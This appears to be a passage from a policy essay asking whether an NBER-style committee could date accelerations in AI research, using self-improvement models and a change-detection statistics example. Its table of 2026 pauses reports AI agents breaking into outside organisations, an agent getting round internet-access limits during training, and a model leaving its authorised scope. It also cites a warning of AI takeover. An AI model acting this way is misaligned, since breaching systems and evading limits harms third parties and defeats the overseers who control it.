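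Evaluators who work inside the company would not necessarily make the evidence more public. METR already had access that it called unprecedented, and readers still had to take its word for the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's right to redact limited the public version, and evaluators inside the company could face the same limit. They might also have more to lose by objecting, since the company could end the arrangement that all their work depended on.

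Evaluators' access would help the public more if its terms specified in advance what they could publish. Anthropic could agree, for example, to publish the index scores of its unreleased models after a fixed number of months, when the scores would be less useful to competitors. It could also let a second reviewer read the full version of a report like METR's and state whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Neither step would require Anthropic to tell competitors how it trains its models.

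## Whether AI policy could afford the delay

METR published its finding 13 months after the date it gave for Anthropic's speed-up. The NBER's committee is often about as slow and does little harm by it. The case against copying the committee for AI rests on five claims:

1. People trust the committee because it waits.
2. Waiting is cheap in a recession, because others act before the committee announces anything.
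3. Nobody acts early on AI acceleration.
4. Losses during the wait compound, and some may be irreversible.
5. A false alarm about AI costs less than a late one.

If all five hold, an AI committee modelled on the NBER's would earn its reputation by announcing things too late to matter.

### Whether trust depends on waiting

The committee named the February 2020 peak after only four months, and it has had no reason to withdraw the date. The fall in economic activity was so steep that no plausible revision could have turned it into growth. In 2008 the committee took a year to name a peak because its indicators conflicted. It seems to wait until new data are unlikely to change its decision.

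An AI committee could also move quickly if the change were enormous, but a doubling in the pace of progress would look more like the mixed evidence of 2008. In May 2026, about seven months after the date METR later chose, Todd still found the signs ambiguous. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Rising prices for computing power might have been a sign of fast-improving algorithms, but he was not sure prices were rising. Seven months, the NBER committee's average lag for a peak, would not have been long enough here.

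The 2020 call is also a limited precedent. The committee had a 42-year record by then, which a new body would lack. Even this announcement, the committee's fastest, came two months after the recession ended, too late to guide decisions during it.

### Who acts before the committee

In the last three recessions, the Federal Reserve and Congress both acted well before the committee announced the peak:

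| Recession | Fed's first rate cut | Fed's target rate before the first cut | Target rate at the announcement | Main stimulus law before the announcement | Committee announced the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 January 2001 | 6.5% | 2% | June 2001 | 26 November 2001 |
| 2007–09 | 18 September 2007 | 5.25% | 1% | February 2008 | 1 December 2008 |
| 2020 | 3 March 2020 | 1.5–1.75% | 0–0.25% | March 2020 | 8 June 2020 |

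In 2001 and 2007 the Fed started cutting interest rates before the economy peaked. In September 2007 it was responding to trouble in the credit markets, which none of the committee's six monthly series covers. In February 2008 Congress passed a stimulus law worth about $150 billion, mostly in tax rebates. At that time, the latest turning point the committee had announced was the trough of November 2001.

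Early action did not prevent an 18-month recession, and the Fed paused its rate cuts, keeping its rate at 2 per cent from the end of April 2008 until October. The GDP figures published by then still showed growth, and officials were worried about inflation. A recession date announced in June might have changed some minds, but the committee could not have justified one with the figures it had. A much larger stimulus of about $787 billion followed in February 2009, after the committee's announcement, but Barack Obama's taking office in January explains the timing better.

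The Fed has a legal duty to pursue high employment and stable prices, so it can act before anyone declares a recession. It sees most of the same monthly figures as the committee, and it can reverse a rate cut within weeks. No US agency has a comparable duty to respond when AI research speeds up. According to ETV Bharat, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, so early action would have to come mainly from the companies.

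### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026:

| When | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | The company could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
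| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent had got round limits on internet access during training |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

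*Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August pause, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's. The Press Trust of India reported that the agent's escape from the internet limits triggered OpenAI's September pause, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters reported OpenAI's early August restrictions and the shelved release.

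Three of the five decisions followed an incident, and the other two followed doubts about a particular model. Faster progress was not the stated reason for any of them. Somebody has to respond to a break-in, but the pace of research can double without any event that demands a response. Anthropic's private estimate of its own speed-up was already just below two in August, but the company paused work that month for security reasons. The pauses were also short or partial. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

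Other things slow AI down without any declaration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites at least 20 US data centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. But these opponents are not responding to the speed of AI research, and their success would not depend on it.

METR's report did prompt a response to the pace itself. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions earlier. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called for a pause until companies were much better at alignment and security, and warned that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a lag like the committee's would use up most or all of the time left. Zvi thinks some people are overreacting to noisy data, but he also thinks it is a mistake to plan as if there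 were plenty of time.

### What a lag means for time horizons

The simplest way to express the cost of waiting is to ask how much models' time horizons would grow during the lag:

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.4-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can handle was doubling every 4 months, compared with a longer-run rate of roughly every 7 months since 2019. At the 4-month rate, if models could handle 10-hour tasks when an acceleration began, their successors could handle 80-hour tasks by the time a committee announced the acceleration a year later.

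These numbers do not measure harm. Much of the growth would have happened anyway, since over 12 months the faster rate produces a horizon only about 2.4 times as long as the slower one would. Time horizons are also measured mostly on programming tasks, and a longer horizon does not show what people will use the model for. Most importantly, a delay does damage only if someone would have acted on an earlier announcement and the action would have worked.

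### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

The claim that losses compound is strongest if AI progress can keep accelerating without extra staff or computing power. People disagree about whether the help from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that AI progress could keep accelerating once AI can do all the work of AI research. Companies could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Forethought estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, probably faster than the number of researchers has been growing. If so, each round of improvements would make the next one larger, and AI could become dramatically more capable within months on the same chips. Experiments need computing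 power and each new model takes months to train, but Forethought thinks companies could plausibly work around both limits.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the AI of 2026, which mostly assists people, is already strong enough to sustain the loop. Their calculation follows the loop round once:

1. Suppose a company doubles its research effort. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so efficiency eventually doubles too.
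2. Doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the computing power used in training, which has gone with about 4.5 more points on the ECI.
3. If 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, the loop sustains itself. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

A rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9 per cent for each extra point a model scores. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic offered in February 2025, when it released its first coding agent and the benefits of AI to programmers were still in doubt. The estimate spreads the fourfold gain over those 16 points. At that rate, doubling research effort leads to a further increase only about half as large, and the effect fades.

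The staff's later estimate of a 12-fold gain changes this less than its size suggests. At an average of 15 per cent a point, that gain would take about 17 points of progress, and staff in October were using a newer model than Opus 4.8.

Other inputs affect the threshold more. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Replacing their threefold figure with this one, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7, so their own 9 per cent is enough. They think the fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, which would weaken the loop, but they also think each point has recently added more to research than before.

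Revenue could also strengthen the loop. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2026 NBER working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. The 15 per cent threshold excludes the effect of revenue because it takes longer to appear.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with a little less than twice as strong on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He points to OpenAI's records of its models doing real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. Their time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was about 15 minutes, whereas benchmarks had suggested about four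 hours. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but doesn't think they differ enough to explain a 16-fold gap.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, expects AI to improve at research as it did at mathematics, where it improved very quickly once it could practise on problems with checkable answers. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, quotes Patel's estimate that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

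Forethought describes what could happen after AI takes over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is about AI that still needs people, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Someone could accept both and conclude that a slow announcement is tolerable now but will become dangerous as automation nears completion.

Better evidence could narrow the dispute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, attributes the disagreement to flawed data about how much software improves when the number of researchers doubles. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests that a shortage of training data could slow progress, because AI can generate practice problems for mathematics and programming much more easily than for work without clear answers. In a note for METR (2026), two members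 of Cunningham's team concluded that the evidence for such bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### A feedback loop that does not show at first

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models the ratio of how much an improvement in AI helps later research to how much harder the remaining problems become. If the ratio is above 1, improvements build on one another across generations of models. When the ratio first passes 1, the extra growth is too small to distinguish from ordinary progress, and a company with a ratio below 1 can also progress very quickly by spending more. The slope of a benchmark index therefore cannot show whether a company's ratio is above 1, which makes acceleration hard to date from benchmark scores.

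The model also limits how fast losses can compound. An improvement speeds up research only once it is in a new model, so even very fast researchers have to wait for the development cycle. In each cycle, a small extra gain grows at most by a factor equal to the ratio. With a 4-month cycle and a ratio of 1.2, it would grow 1.4-fold in 7 months and 1.7-fold in 12. With a ratio of 2, it would grow 3.4-fold and 8-fold. Nobody has measured the ratio. Toby Ord argues similarly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can become effectively infinite only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

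An acceleration could also end by itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves some of the methods used in training until the other methods limit further progress. Code that runs at half its maximum speed, for example, can only double in speed. A spurt that lasted less than a year could be over before a body like the committee announced it, as the 2020 recession was.

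### Decisions that are hard to undo

A recession does lasting damage to some people, but output eventually recovers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, argues that very fast technological progress would force governments to make hard-to-reverse decisions, including who controls the most powerful systems. It imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, but people would still have thought and met at their normal speed, and many institutions would have kept their usual schedules.

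In the future Forethought fears, a 7-month lag would cover almost six years of events at the old pace. If progress is only twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the same lag covers 14 months. The argument from irreversible losses is therefore much stronger for that future than for the pace METR estimated.

Smith doubts that earlier action would help even then. He argues that halving the pace of progress might move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, but that alignment research would fall behind as soon as the explosion began. But some preparations don't depend on alignment research keeping up. The Forethought paper recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and settling legal questions early, and two more years would help with both.

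### What a false alarm would cost

A false alarm about AI could cause a needless pause. Stopping one kind of training for two weeks would do fairly little harm, but a long halt at one company would do more, especially if less cautious rivals overtook it.

A mistaken signal also makes people less likely to believe the next one. The forecasting firm ECRI lost some of its reputation when the recession it predicted in 2011 did not happen. An AI body would probably lose more credibility, since it would have no record of correct calls to offset the mistake.

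Even a correct declaration could encourage a race. Cunningham and colleagues expect that if AI progress could sustain itself, companies would get a high return from buying more chips and data, which would speed up progress further. Every investor would learn from a trusted announcement that this had begun. Anthropic cut details from METR's report partly because those details could help other developers speed up. Leaving such details out of an announcement would make it less useful to rivals, but they would still learn that a working method exists.

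Whether a false alarm does less harm than a late one depends on how people respond to it. If they add security checks and report more often, the false alarm is almost certainly less harmful. If the industry halts training or a government decides to race, it might not be.

### The trade-off between speed and false alarms

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output, is a standard statistical method for detecting a change in a noisy series. Suppose an index normally gains 1.25 points a month, an acceleration would raise that to 2.5, and each monthly gain varies randomly by about 1.25 points. The two rates are invented but close to the ECI's recent pace and Anthropic's faster one.

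Each month, the tester subtracts 1.875, the midpoint between the two paces, from the gain and multiplies the result by 0.8, which is the difference between the paces divided by the square of the noise. The resulting score is positive if the month looks more like the fast pace and negative if it looks more like the slow one. The tester keeps a running total of the scores, resetting it to zero whenever it would turn negative, and raises the alarm when it passes a threshold.

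| Month | Gain in points | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | +1.7 | 2.0 |

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The usual rough formula is:

average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information per month

The information per month is the square of the difference between the two paces, divided by twice the square of the noise. Here it is 0.5. Allowing one false alarm every 10 years (120 months) gives a delay of ln(120) ÷ 0.5, or about 10 months. Allowing one every 100 years gives a delay of about 14 months. If the noise doubles, the information per month falls to a quarter and both delays quadruple.

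The formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, and it exaggerates these delays. A closer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives shorter ones:

| | Rough formula | Closer approximation |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm in 10 years | 10 months | 6 months |
| One false alarm in 100 years | 14 months | 11 months |
| One in 10 years, noise doubled | 38 months | 16 months |
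| One in 100 years, noise doubled | 57 months | 32 months |

At the lower noise level, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about four and a half months of delay under both methods. If a real acceleration comes about once in ten years, the stricter setting avoids 0.9 false alarms over that time and delays one real alarm by four and a half months. It is worth choosing only if a false alarm does more harm than about five months of delay.

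Better data help more than a looser threshold. By the rough formula, a second index with equally large but unrelated errors would double the information and halve the delay without adding false alarms. Real AI indexes share many benchmarks, so their errors overlap and the gain would be smaller. The test also assumes the analyst knows both paces in advance and gets a new score every month, which is not true for outsiders who see only released models.

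### Fast signals and a slow date

The committee can wait until it is confident of a date because the Fed, Congress and the designers of trigger rules handle the quick response. An AI body could divide the work the same way, with provisional signals that lead to action and a final date that comes much later.

The fast part could have two levels. The first might tolerate one false alarm a year, which in the example above would cut the average delay to about three months. It would trigger only easily reversed steps, such as monthly reports, security checks and giving evaluators access to unreleased models. The second, set at one false alarm in ten years, might require a company to show that its safeguards work before starting a larger training run. To keep mistakes from becoming permanent, each measure would lapse after a few months unless new data justified renewing it.

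Signals could use more than benchmark scores, which may not show a self-amplifying loop until late. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they think companies could feasibly publish, including how fast training methods are improving, how research spending is split among staff, experiments and AI use, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking managers how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

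A separate committee would set the final date a year or more later, when the evidence had settled. It would also date the end of the acceleration and list the signals that had been wrong. Researchers would need that list to test the fast signals the way Michaillat tested his against the NBER's dates.

One objection to this arrangement is that journalists and politicians may ignore the word "provisional", just as many people remember the two-quarter rule and forget the conditions that came with it. A signal that leads to restrictions also gives companies a reason to keep their figures below the threshold, for example by delaying tests of a strong new model. Evaluators with direct access could catch some of this, but only if the company could not dismiss them for objecting.

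Grading the signals may also come too late to be useful, because an AI committee might date only one acceleration, and by then the decisions that depended on the signals would have been made. False alarms would still provide some evidence, since there would probably be more of them than real accelerations.

The most serious objection is that a three-month signal may still be too slow. If Burtsev is right, a loop can start to amplify itself before any index shows it, and changing the threshold cannot recover that time. Forethought therefore recommends both watching for early signs and putting strong safeguards in place before companies automate AI research. Under that policy, existing safeguards would have to hold for longer if the signal came late, but governments would not be starting from nothing.
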